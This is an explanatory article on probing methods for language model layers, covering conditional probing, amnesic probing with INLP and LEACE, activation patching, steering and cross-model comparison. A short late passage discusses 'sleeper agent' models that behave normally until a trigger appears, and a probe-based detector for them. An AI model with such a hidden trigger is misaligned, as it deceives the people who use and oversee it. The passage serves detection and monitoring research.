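The rise is also ambiguous, because Yan's probes read only the last input token and the model may compute the sum at an earlier position, such as the end of the second number. The jump around layer 16 would then mark where attention copies the sum to the last token.

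The layer at which accuracy rises also depends on the examples. Yan interprets the results as a sequence of stages in which the sum and the carries become readable by about layer 19 and the answer's individual digits reach high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28. But each sum probe had to choose among neighbouring values such as 500 to 509, where naming the sum is the same as naming its last digit. The digit probes covered a wider range of three-digit sums. On the narrow range, a probe could succeed by reading the sum's magnitude very precisely. Over the wide range, the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so a linear probe needs a separate representation of it. At least part of the apparent order may therefore come from how Yan built the two datasets.

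### A peak in the middle layers

Part-of-speech accuracy can peak in the middle layers because, with depth, a hidden state gains information about the context but may lose information about the word itself. Both kinds of information help predict part of speech, so accuracy peaks where the losses begin to exceed the gains. It can fall after that point even if the contextual information never declines.

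Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to separate these trends. The usual way to account for layer 0 is to subtract its score:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

Here φ(X) is the hidden state at the layer of interest, B is the layer 0 vector for the same word, and Perf is a probe's performance on held-out data. This difference penalises a layer for losing anything that B contains. Conditional probing instead gives B to both probes:

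Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are placed end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same size. Suppose layer 0 is enough to tag 90 of every 100 words, and a late layer contains only what is needed to tag the other 10. Subtracting the baseline gives the late layer a large negative score. A probe given both vectors could ideally tag all 100 words, so conditional probing gives the late layer a score of 10 points. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the result estimates the usable information that the layer adds to layer 0.

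Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT. With the baseline subtracted, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available at layer 0 decayed, while the part not readable from layer 0 persisted into deeper layers. Both curves lie between about 0.18 and 0.23 bits, so the amounts are small. Conditioning on layer 0 reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations but left the trends unchanged for named entities and sentiment.

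The same method helps with the ELMo reversal, in which layer 1 had higher accuracy but layer 2 had higher selectivity. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditioning on the baseline instead gives 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 is still ahead, but about half of its lead came from information already in the word vectors.

It is less clear what the persistent part consists of. Words used with an unusual tag, such as "love" as a noun in a corpus where it is mostly a verb, do not explain it in most of the models Kunz and Kuhlmann tested. They used seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, and scored words with their most common tag separately from the rest. They confirmed that conditional scores generally peak at deeper layers than ordinary ones, but in five of the seven models the conditional score fell faster in the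 later layers for unusual tags than for common ones.

### A decline in the last layers

A decline in accuracy in the late layers may mean that the model discards the property, as is often assumed, or that it stores the property in a form the probe cannot read. Li and Subramani provide the broadest recent evidence on this question, from 25 models ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They probed 19 models on English and six on Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, predicting each word's lemma and inflection, such as past tense or plural.

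Lemma accuracy with linear probes started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. DeBERTa-v3-Large fell from 0.9 to 0.3, while Pythia-6.9B stayed fairly accurate in its deeper layers. Across languages, the fall was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. The decline was milder with a multilayer probe. Li and Subramani conclude that models store lemmas linearly in early layers and increasingly nonlinearly in later ones.

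They measure this with the linear separability gap, which is the nonlinear probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's at the same layer. A large positive gap suggests that the layer holds the property in a form a linear probe cannot read. Their reports of this gap for lemmas conflict. They say in their main results that the nonlinear probe is more accurate in all languages, but in their analysis of the gap across languages, the linear probe is more accurate by 0.2 to 0.5, a lead that shrinks with depth.

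The gap can be negative because the multilayer probe had only 64 hidden units with which to distinguish thousands of lemmas, while a linear probe on Llama 3.1 could use all 4,096 numbers of the hidden state. The multilayer probe therefore can't reproduce every linear probe, and the gap reflects this bottleneck as well as any nonlinearity. When the multilayer probe is more accurate despite the bottleneck, that is good evidence of nonlinear storage, but when it is less accurate, the reason is unclear. On both accounts, the linear probe's accuracy falls relative to the multilayer probe's as depth increases. This supports the view that a change of format explains part of the decline, but some of it may still be a real loss.

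The curve for inflection was very different. Linear and multilayer probes both scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, except in Turkish, where accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.92. Li and Subramani conclude that inflection stays linearly readable at every layer. But on the same hidden states, their third kind of probe, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored between 0.65 and 0.90 and declined with depth. Each decision in a tree typically depends on one coordinate of the hidden state, so a forest does badly when the information is spread across many coordinates.

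The training task may also help explain the decline in lemma accuracy. A left-to-right model uses each position to predict the next word, so the identity of the current word may become less prominent near the output. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions, showed the steepest decline among the English models.

### Token position and pooling

A layer profile also depends on which token the probe reads, or on how the researcher combines several tokens' vectors into one. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) examines which tokens account for BERT's scores on properties of whole sentences. Information about tense and number was concentrated in the token "##s", which BERT's tokenizer produces when it splits a final -s from a word. Tokens that end a sentence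 carried positional information up through the layers.

Li and Subramani represent a split word by its last piece, which can affect their accuracy curves. In many languages the last piece is often the inflectional ending, so a probe can read the inflection at layer 0, before the model has done any computation. The last piece may contain little information about the lemma until attention brings it in from the earlier pieces. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the last piece may not be the best choice for every model.

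Averaging over positions can make the curve rise at a layer where the model has computed nothing new about the sentence. A linear probe's score on an average vector equals the average of its scores on the individual vectors. If one token in a sentence of 20 carries the property, its signal is a twentieth as strong in the average as at its own position, and the other 19 tokens add noise. If attention then copies the property to all 20 positions, the signal in the average becomes 20 times stronger, and the curve rises at that layer.

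In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) examined layers and token positions together. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, diagrams of nodes connected by arrows and asked it questions such as the colour of node A. Within the language model, probe accuracy at the image positions barely changed from layer to layer. At the question positions, accuracy for most properties increased sharply at the tokens that name the node or arrow in question. A plot of accuracy by layer at only the image positions would have been almost flat and would not have shown this transfer of information to the question tokens.

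Yoshida and colleagues scored each layer by taking the highest accuracy at any image position for each diagram layout, then averaging these maxima over several layouts. This measures whether the property is readable anywhere in the layer's image positions, but chance inflates the score. Arrow direction has two possible answers, and each layout has 200 test images, so a guessing probe would have an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The best of 100 independent guessing probes would average about 59%. Scores at neighbouring positions are not independent, so the actual bias is probably smaller. Averaging over layouts does not remove the bias because the maximum is taken first, but choosing the position on separate validation data would.

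### Peak, onset and centre of gravity

To compare many curves, researchers usually reduce each to a single number. Take a model with these accuracies at layers 0 to 4:

| Layer | Accuracy | Gain over layer 0 | Change from previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The peak layer is the one with the highest score, here layer 2. It is the most common summary of the curve but one of the least stable, since a single point separates layers 2 and 3. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of how language models represent syntax, lists scores for three training seeds of the probe at each model's best setting. They were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, and 1.000, 0.979 and 0.979 for Qwen3-14B Instruct. All the listed scores are multiples of 1/48 after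 rounding, which suggests a test set of 48 items. With 48 items, an accuracy of 0.6 has a standard error of about 7 points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one layer is better than another. Reporting every layer whose score is statistically indistinguishable from the best is more informative than naming only the peak.

The onset layer is the first layer at which the score passes a threshold. In the table, the onset is layer 1 if the threshold is 0.93, halfway between the accuracy at layer 0 and the peak, and layer 2 if the threshold is 0.95. Yan's criterion, accuracy at or near 100%, would arguably give no onset. The threshold therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the curve.

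The centre of gravity uses all the layers. It is the average layer index, weighted by each layer's score a(l):

centre of gravity = Σ l · a(l) / Σ a(l)

In the example this is 9.43 / 4.68 = 2.0. A flat curve over five layers would also give 2.0. All the accuracies are at least 0.9, so the differences between them hardly affect the weights. Subtracting layer 0's accuracy from each layer's first removes this problem. The weights are then the gains in the third column, and the result is 0.43 / 0.18 = 2.4. This number describes the shape of the improvement, but it is sensitive to noise when the total gain is small, and it makes little sense when some layers score below layer 0.

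### Mixing weights and the expected layer

Tenney and colleagues argue that a probe on a single layer cannot show where a model resolves a property, because the relevant information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. They therefore gave their probes a weighted mixture of layers:

mixture = γ · (s(0) h(0) + s(1) h(1) + … + s(L) h(L))

Here L is the number of layers, the scalar mixing weights s(l) are positive numbers that sum to one, and γ scales the result. Training sets the weights and γ together with the rest of the probe. Tenney and colleagues then compute a centre of gravity, Σ l · s(l), from the weights instead of from accuracies.

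Mixing weights show which combination of layers the probe uses, not how much information each layer contains. If two layers hold the same information in the same form, the probe can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing its predictions. Layers with longer vectors can also contribute more at the same weight. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which used the same method on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, points out that the weights are fitted only to the training data, so they do not indicate how important a layer is for new examples. Still, the weights in that study mostly formed smooth curves when sorted by layer, although the probe was not given the order of the layers. The paper takes this as a sign that the models add and remove useful information gradually.

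The second summary from Tenney and colleagues is the expected layer. For each l they train a cumulative probe, which sees a mixture of layers 0 to l only. The improvement from one cumulative probe to the next is

Δ(l) = Score(0 to l) − Score(0 to l − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer index weighted by these improvements:

expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), with both sums running from l = 1 to L

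It estimates the average depth at which a probe has enough information to label an example correctly, counting only the examples it could not label correctly from layer 0.

The formula works only with cumulative scores. A cumulative probe can give a new layer almost no weight, so apart from training noise its score should not fall as layers are added. Accuracies from separate layers can fall. For the last column of the table, the numerator is 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.03 and the denominator is 0.03, so the formula gives an impossible "expected layer" of −1. If the accuracy at layer 4 were 0.905 instead of 0.93, the result would be −26. If cumulative probes on the same model scored 0.90, 0.94, 0.965, 0.97 and 0.97, the improvements would be 0.04, 0.025, 0.005 and 0, and the expected layer would be 0.105 / 0.07 = 1.5. This is earlier than the peak of the single-layer curve because most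 of the improvement comes from layer 1.

### Does BERT follow the classical pipeline?

Before neural language models, software for analysing text usually worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and resolved coreference. Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT represents these steps in the same order, from part of speech in earlier layers to coreference in later ones. They also found that the order can differ in individual sentences, where BERT often revises a low-level decision, such as a word's tag, after higher-level information becomes available.

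The summary statistics behind this result support a weaker claim than the standard picture of BERT's layers that came from it. The expected layer excludes everything already solved at layer 0, so for part of speech it describes only the roughly 11% of tags that the embeddings got wrong. It is also an average, so two tasks can have different expected layers even if the model works on both across most of its depth. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* found a similar order in its two models, but with the information for each task spread over many layers. The trends differed even within part-of-speech tagging, and nouns and adjectives became harder to identify in the later layers.

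Niu, Lu and Penn challenged the claim in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They re-examined the experiments by Tenney and colleagues, along with a related study from the same year, and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers is inconclusive. They then built a probe that accounts for token positions, random seeds and the stage of the probe's training as well as layers, and found regularities stronger than those tied to depth. They object to explaining BERT's internal structure by layer depth alone, but do not deny that the structure reflects linguistic distinctions.

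### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann questioned the pipeline from another direction. In a pipeline built by people, the part-of-speech tagger is the program that adds the tags, however long later programs keep them. By analogy, they argue, a property's place in a model should be where information about it appears, which need not be where accuracy is highest. The simplest measure of this is the change in accuracy from the previous layer. Their preferred measure applies conditional probing to neighbouring layers:

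gain(l) = Acc([h(l); h(l − 1)]) − Acc(h(l − 1))

This does not penalise a layer for dropping something the previous layer contained. To compare tasks, they set negative gains to zero and divide each gain by the sum over all layers. For the simple changes in the table above, this procedure assigns two thirds of the gain to layer 1 and one third to layer 2.

They tested two pairs of tasks on the seven BERT models. In the first pair, the probe predicted parts of speech, scored separately for words with their most common tag and words with another tag. In the second, it predicted the position of a word's grammatical parent (the word it depends on) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). If the models worked from simple to complex, unusual tags should appear after common ones, and grandparents after parents. The averages over the seven models were:

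| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 75.7% |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 1.3 | 76.5% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67.1% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61.5% |

If we compare the layers where accuracy is highest, common and unusual tags are in the expected order, and so are parents and grandparents. If we compare gains in accuracy instead, information about unusual tags appears earlier than information about common ones, which is the opposite of the expected order. The largest gains for parents and grandparents are at almost the same layer, and only the share of gains in the early layers supports the expected order.

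The largest gains came in the first layers for every task. Layer 1 is the first layer where a word's hidden state can include information about its context, so Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the features that help most are shallower than the middle-layer peaks suggest. This agrees with their earlier finding that probes can identify a word's neighbours from BERT's lower layers.

Gains also have weaknesses. Embeddings already predict most common tags, so the total gain for those tags is small and its division among layers is unreliable. Setting negative gains to zero also turns random fluctuations in the later layers into apparent contributions. Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged over ten seeds, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They add that residual connections let information bypass a layer. If a property became less readable at one layer and more readable at the next, the measure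 would count the recovery as new information.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's results also varied widely between models. Accuracy on unusual tags peaked at layer 4 in the Finnish BERT and at layer 11 in the German one. Layer 1 contributed 52% of the gains on these tags in the Swedish model and 3% in the Turkish one. Li and Subramani, by contrast, stress how consistent their curves were across 25 models. The two findings are compatible because Li and Subramani compared broad trends, such as whether accuracy falls with depth, while Kunz and Kuhlmann compared exact layers and shares. Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute the differences to the languages, since the seven models also differ in training data and some training details. They suggest training parallel models with these other variables held constant.

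## Testing whether the model uses the property at that layer

As the example of "love" showed, a probe can read a property at layers where the model no longer uses it. To test whether the model uses the property at a given layer, researchers remove it from the hidden states there, swap in activations from another input, or add a direction that represents the property, and then see whether the model's output changes.

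### Properties the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a model can encode a property that its training task gives it no reason to use. Their task was natural language inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is the same in every example, so it cannot help a model choose between the three answers. They trained sentence encoders on this set and, for comparison, on an equally large sample of the full data. They then tested whether a probe with one hidden layer could tell past from present tense in new sentences.

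For an encoder that averaged the states of a bidirectional LSTM, the probe scored 82.8% when tense was useless for the task and 82.9% when it was useful. Guessing would give 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, and with three other encoders. Probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 points between the two versions of an encoder.

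Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the LSTM encoder started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance and again about the same whether or not the task could use tense. In an artificial version of the experiment, an encoder judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller encoders.

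Almost any information about a text helps a language model predict words, so few linguistic properties are useless to it. However, a probe may find a property at a layer where the model doesn't use it.

### Removing the property

The standard removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced as a way to strip attributes such as gender from representations. As a test of use, it works like this:

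1. Train a linear probe for the property on the hidden states at layer L.
2. Delete the directions that the probe reads. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new hidden state is h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. It has no component along w, so this probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states and delete its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.
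4. Run the model, apply all the deletions to its hidden states at layer L, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
5. Measure how much worse the model does at its own task, such as predicting words.

Many studies delete one direction and skip step 3. *Refit the Probe* shows why this is not enough. Suppose a hidden state holds the label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if the next layer reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was still available in the hidden state.

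In a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, yet a refitted probe still scored 100%. In other networks, deleting one direction had almost no effect, so the property looked irrelevant. Full INLP led to the opposite conclusion. It lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89 in two pretrained models, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03.

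*Refit the Probe* also warns that the probe and the deletion must act on the same vector. Some software returns the last layer's hidden state after a final normalisation step, while an intervention changes it before that step. The mismatch produces no error message, and it affects the last layer, which matters for many claims about late layers.

### Amnesic probing of BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to BERT-base and introduced the method's two main controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, since any large deletion may harm the model. The second gives the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrains its output layer. If performance recovers, losing the property can explain the damage; if it does not, the deletion also removed other information.

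BERT's training task is to fill in words that a mask token hides. In the first experiment, the words were visible and the model had only to reproduce them, which it did with 94% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues deleted each property from the final hidden states, with these results:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
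|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but deleting that information did not reduce the model's word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. The table supports the result for phrase boundaries better than it supports this general conclusion. Ranking the six properties by probe accuracy and by the drop in word accuracy gives a correlation of −0.09, but random deletion also causes most of the drop for grammatical relations. If importance is instead the difference between the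 last two columns, the correlation becomes 0.58, though six properties are too few to distinguish that from zero. Elazar and colleagues caution against ranking properties by importance because the deletions differ so much in size.

Comparing the effect across types of word is more informative. With the words masked, deleting the distinction among the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. The model often predicted a noun or a verb where a function word belonged, as one would expect if it had lost part-of-speech information in particular.

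Elazar and colleagues then deleted the 12-tag distinction from one layer at a time. With visible words, probes could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but deletion did the most harm at layer 11, where it reduced performance by 41 points more than the random control did. With masked words, deletion did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes read the property accurately only towards the last layers. Probe accuracy therefore poorly predicted where deletion would do the most harm. *Refit the Probe* found a similar mismatch in every pretrained model it examined, where probe accuracy peaked several blocks later than the damage from deleting the probe's direction.

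The late peak for visible words may also occur because too few layers remain to repair a late deletion, which makes the late layers look important. After a deletion in any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered to within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. After a deletion in the second half of the network, they stayed 17 to 46 points below it. The model can apparently repair an early deletion, but after a deletion at layer 11 only one layer remains to do so.

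The size of the deletions is a more serious problem. BERT's hidden states have only 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions, even if some overlap, leaves little intact. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection takes the average hidden state of each class, subtracts the average of all the others, and deletes the resulting directions in one step. LEACE calculates a deletion that provably removes all linear information about the labels. Both needed only one direction per class. The table gives word accuracy after deleting the property, then after deleting as many random directions:

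| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this repetition, INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. The gentler methods passed it every time, and their results confirm that BERT uses all three properties. But the estimated effect of grammatical relations shrinks from 87 points in the original study to about 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. These figures come from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that other runs gave similar results. Deletion can show that a model uses a property, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the deletion method.

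### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching, also called causal tracing, replaces a hidden state instead of deleting part of it. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher stores every hidden state. In the corrupted run, noise or zeros replace the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the subject. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies in the clean hidden state at one layer and position. The effect of this restoration is

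(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of the correct answer. For this prompt, GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. A restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have an effect of 0.5.

Copying a whole hidden state from one input to another transfers everything it contains. A large effect shows that the state carries something the answer depends on, but not that this is the property the probe detects. One solution is to use two inputs that differ only in the property, such as sentences with a singular and a plural subject. Barez and colleagues describe another, which is to copy only the part of the hidden state that lies in the subspace the probe uses. If the output then shifts towards the value of the input it was copied from, that part was enough to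 change it. One control is to copy a random subspace of equal rank. Another is to swap between inputs with the same value, which should leave the relevant output unchanged.

These controls do not rule out every error. *Refit the Probe* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which swapping a subspace changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. Patching shows that changing the subspace is sufficient to alter the output, while removal tests whether the property is necessary, so the two are most convincing together.

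An intervention can also help locate where a model computes a property, if researchers measure its effect on both the probe's output and the model's. Teplica and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the last layer whether a model would answer a factual question correctly. They then patched hidden states in some runs and zeroed the output of attention or feed-forward modules in others. In eight models, the probe's confidence and the model's accuracy responded largely to the same interventions. This is evidence that both depend on information from the same parts of the network, but it does not show that the model uses its own confidence.

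### Adding a direction

Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at one layer:

h′ = h + αd

The direction d is often the mean hidden state of examples that have the property minus the mean of examples that lack it, and α sets how strongly it is applied. *Line of Sight* (2025) did this with models that process images and text. The researchers subtracted one image class's average hidden state from another's, added the difference at every image position, then measured whether the model's caption described the class they had steered towards instead of the image it was shown.

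The basic control is a random direction of the same length. The researcher should also try several intervention strengths and check that the output remains coherent. A positive result shows that the direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on this direction for ordinary inputs, because a strong intervention may produce hidden states that never occur naturally.

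A negative result can come from too small a dose or a badly chosen measure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read the truth perfectly, but adding its direction left the rate of truthful answers at zero in 1,000 trials at each dose, which rules out an increase of more than 0.3 percentage points. The doses were at most 8.6% of the typical length of a hidden state, though, and because the rate started at zero, the experiment could only have detected an increase. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which steering at a site verified to be causally important had an effect that grew steadily with the dose but remained insufficient. Reporting only whether the behaviour changed would have hidden this partial effect.

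### Null results and collateral damage

The model may use a property even if deleting it has no effect. The deletion may have been incomplete, other positions or components may hold a copy, or later layers may restore it. Training new probes after the deletion, at the same layer and at every later one, can detect incomplete removal and later recovery. Copies elsewhere are harder to rule out. Deleting one component at a time may miss them, so Teplica and colleagues also deleted random subsets of components together and used a regression to estimate what each contributed.

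*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studies Minerva-7B, a language model that gave false answers to some questions even though the correct answer could be recovered from its activations. A probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Deleting the probe's direction restored the correct answer in none of 25 cases, while deleting a direction tied to the false answer restored it in 11. The false answers therefore did not depend on the probe's direction. They may still have depended on the property, because by the argument in *Refit the Probe*, deleting one direction cannot rule that out.

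A large effect may instead come from general damage to the model, as when random deletions destroyed BERT's word prediction. Checks for such damage can be too lenient. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer wrongly. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

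Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Deleting the same number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On held-out statements, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that it still worked properly. But in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. They interpret this as the expected result of removing evidence for "True". The deletion could also have biased the model towards "False" largely regardless of the statement, which checking the format of the answers would not detect. A better check is whether performance on unrelated tasks stays the same after the deletion.

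The results still show that alignment with a probe is a poor way to pick out the features that drive the output. The comparison favored the more effective features, though, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Even a sound causal test may not show where to intervene for another purpose. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared activation patching with model editing on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. Patching the feed-forward modules identified the layers that carried each fact. ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward module, was then used at different layers to replace the fact with a false one. If a fact is best changed where it is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest patching effects.

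The patching effect was a poor predictor of editing success. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching effect for the individual fact raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for patching to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in scores on average, which left more for patching to explain, but patching never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit closely imitated patching, by forcing the model to give the correct answer to a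 prompt with a noisy subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. This fits the residual stream, to which every block adds. Patching locates the hidden states that carry a fact, while editing success depends on where a change to the weights most effectively alters the output, so they do not conclude that patching gives wrong answers. Their evidence comes from short English prompts about simple facts and from models of up to 6 billion parameters. A researcher making a claim based on probing should name the operation, because the layer where a property is most readable, the layer where removing it does most harm and the layer where it is easiest to change may all differ.

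### When decodability is enough

Some uses of a probe need no causal test. An alarm that sounds when a model is about to behave dangerously, for example, only has to be accurate, whether or not the model uses the signal that triggers it. Barez and colleagues give the example of detectors for "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from a few question-and-answer pairs, such as one in which the assistant says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says it is not. They averaged the hidden states for each kind of answer, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and used a hidden state's component along that direction as the alarm score. In over 99% of pairs of one triggered and one normal input, the triggered input scored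 higher, although the detector's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to an audit for sensitive information. If a probe can recover a person's gender from stored representations, anyone who obtains those representations can recover it too, whether or not the model uses gender. Ravichander and colleagues likewise accept probing as a way to learn what information a later system could get from a representation.

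Showing that a probe works as a monitor requires low error rates on the inputs it will receive in use, including ones unlike its training data. A probe that relies on a correlate of the property will fail on inputs where the correlation does not hold. Testing whether the model uses the probe's direction may help predict such failures, but it cannot replace measuring them.

### Matching claims to evidence

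| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is readable at layer L | A stated type of probe beats the most common label on held-out data, with controls for memorisation |
| Layer L first computes it | The probe gains accuracy over layer L − 1 at L, earlier layers do not hold the property at another token position, and the gain disappears when zeros replace what block L adds |
| The model uses it at layer L | Removing it at L harms the output more than removing a random subspace of equal rank, a refitted probe can no longer read it, and unrelated abilities survive |
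| The model does not use it at layer L | Removing it leaves the output unchanged, and refitted probes, including nonlinear ones, cannot read it at L or any later layer |
| Layer L is the best place to change it | The intended change works better at L than at the other layers tried |

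## Making probe results from two models comparable

One model can give a higher probe score than another for reasons that have nothing to do with the property. BERT-base has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096. The two models also split text into different tokens, and Llama reads only from left to right. Running the same probing code on both does not make the measurements the same. The main differences are:

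| What differs | How it can distort the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width | A linear probe on wider vectors has more weights and overfits more easily | More training data, projection to equal width, regularisation tuned for each model |
| Vector norms | Weight penalties and mixing weights depend on the scale of the vectors | Standardise the vectors of each layer first |
| Tokenizer | The same word may occupy one position in one model and three in the other | Label whole words and combine their pieces in the same way |
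| Token position | A left-to-right model has not yet seen the words that follow | Read a position after all the relevant text |
| Number of layers searched | More layers give more chances of a lucky score | Choose the layer on validation data |
| Total number of layers | Layer 6 is halfway through one model and near the start of another | Plot both absolute and relative depth |

### Hidden width and training data

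Zhu and colleagues describe a probing setup by its task, model and probe. They observe that comparisons usually change only the model or only the probe, to avoid confounds. When two models differ in width, changing the model also changes the probe.

A linear probe for two classes on vectors of width d has d weights and a bias. It can perfectly fit any labelling of d + 1 training points in general position, meaning that they do not all lie in one hyperplane. This is because requiring an output of +1 for one class and −1 for the other gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels are. At width 4,096, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 2,000 such points, including a random one. At width 768, the guarantee ends at 769 points. The chance of perfectly fitting a random labelling then falls to one half at 1,538 points, or 2(d + 1), and is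 negligible at 2,000.

If a probe fits its training data perfectly, many different probes would fit equally well, so the regularisation and the training procedure determine which one the researcher gets. That probe may still work on new data. The wider of the two models may score too low because its probe overfits, or higher because the property is easier to separate in more dimensions. The researcher cannot tell these cases apart from the test score alone.

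Increasing the training data in proportion to width can make probes on models of different widths more comparable. With 2,000 examples, a model of width 768 has 2.6 examples per dimension, and a model of width 4,096 would need about 10,700 to match it. Zhu and colleagues estimate data requirements from a bound in which the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers. A probe with d + 1 weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32(d+1)) possible settings, so the requirement grows roughly in proportion to width. Their worked example counts only 2^32 × (d + 1) settings, which makes the requirement appear almost independent of width.

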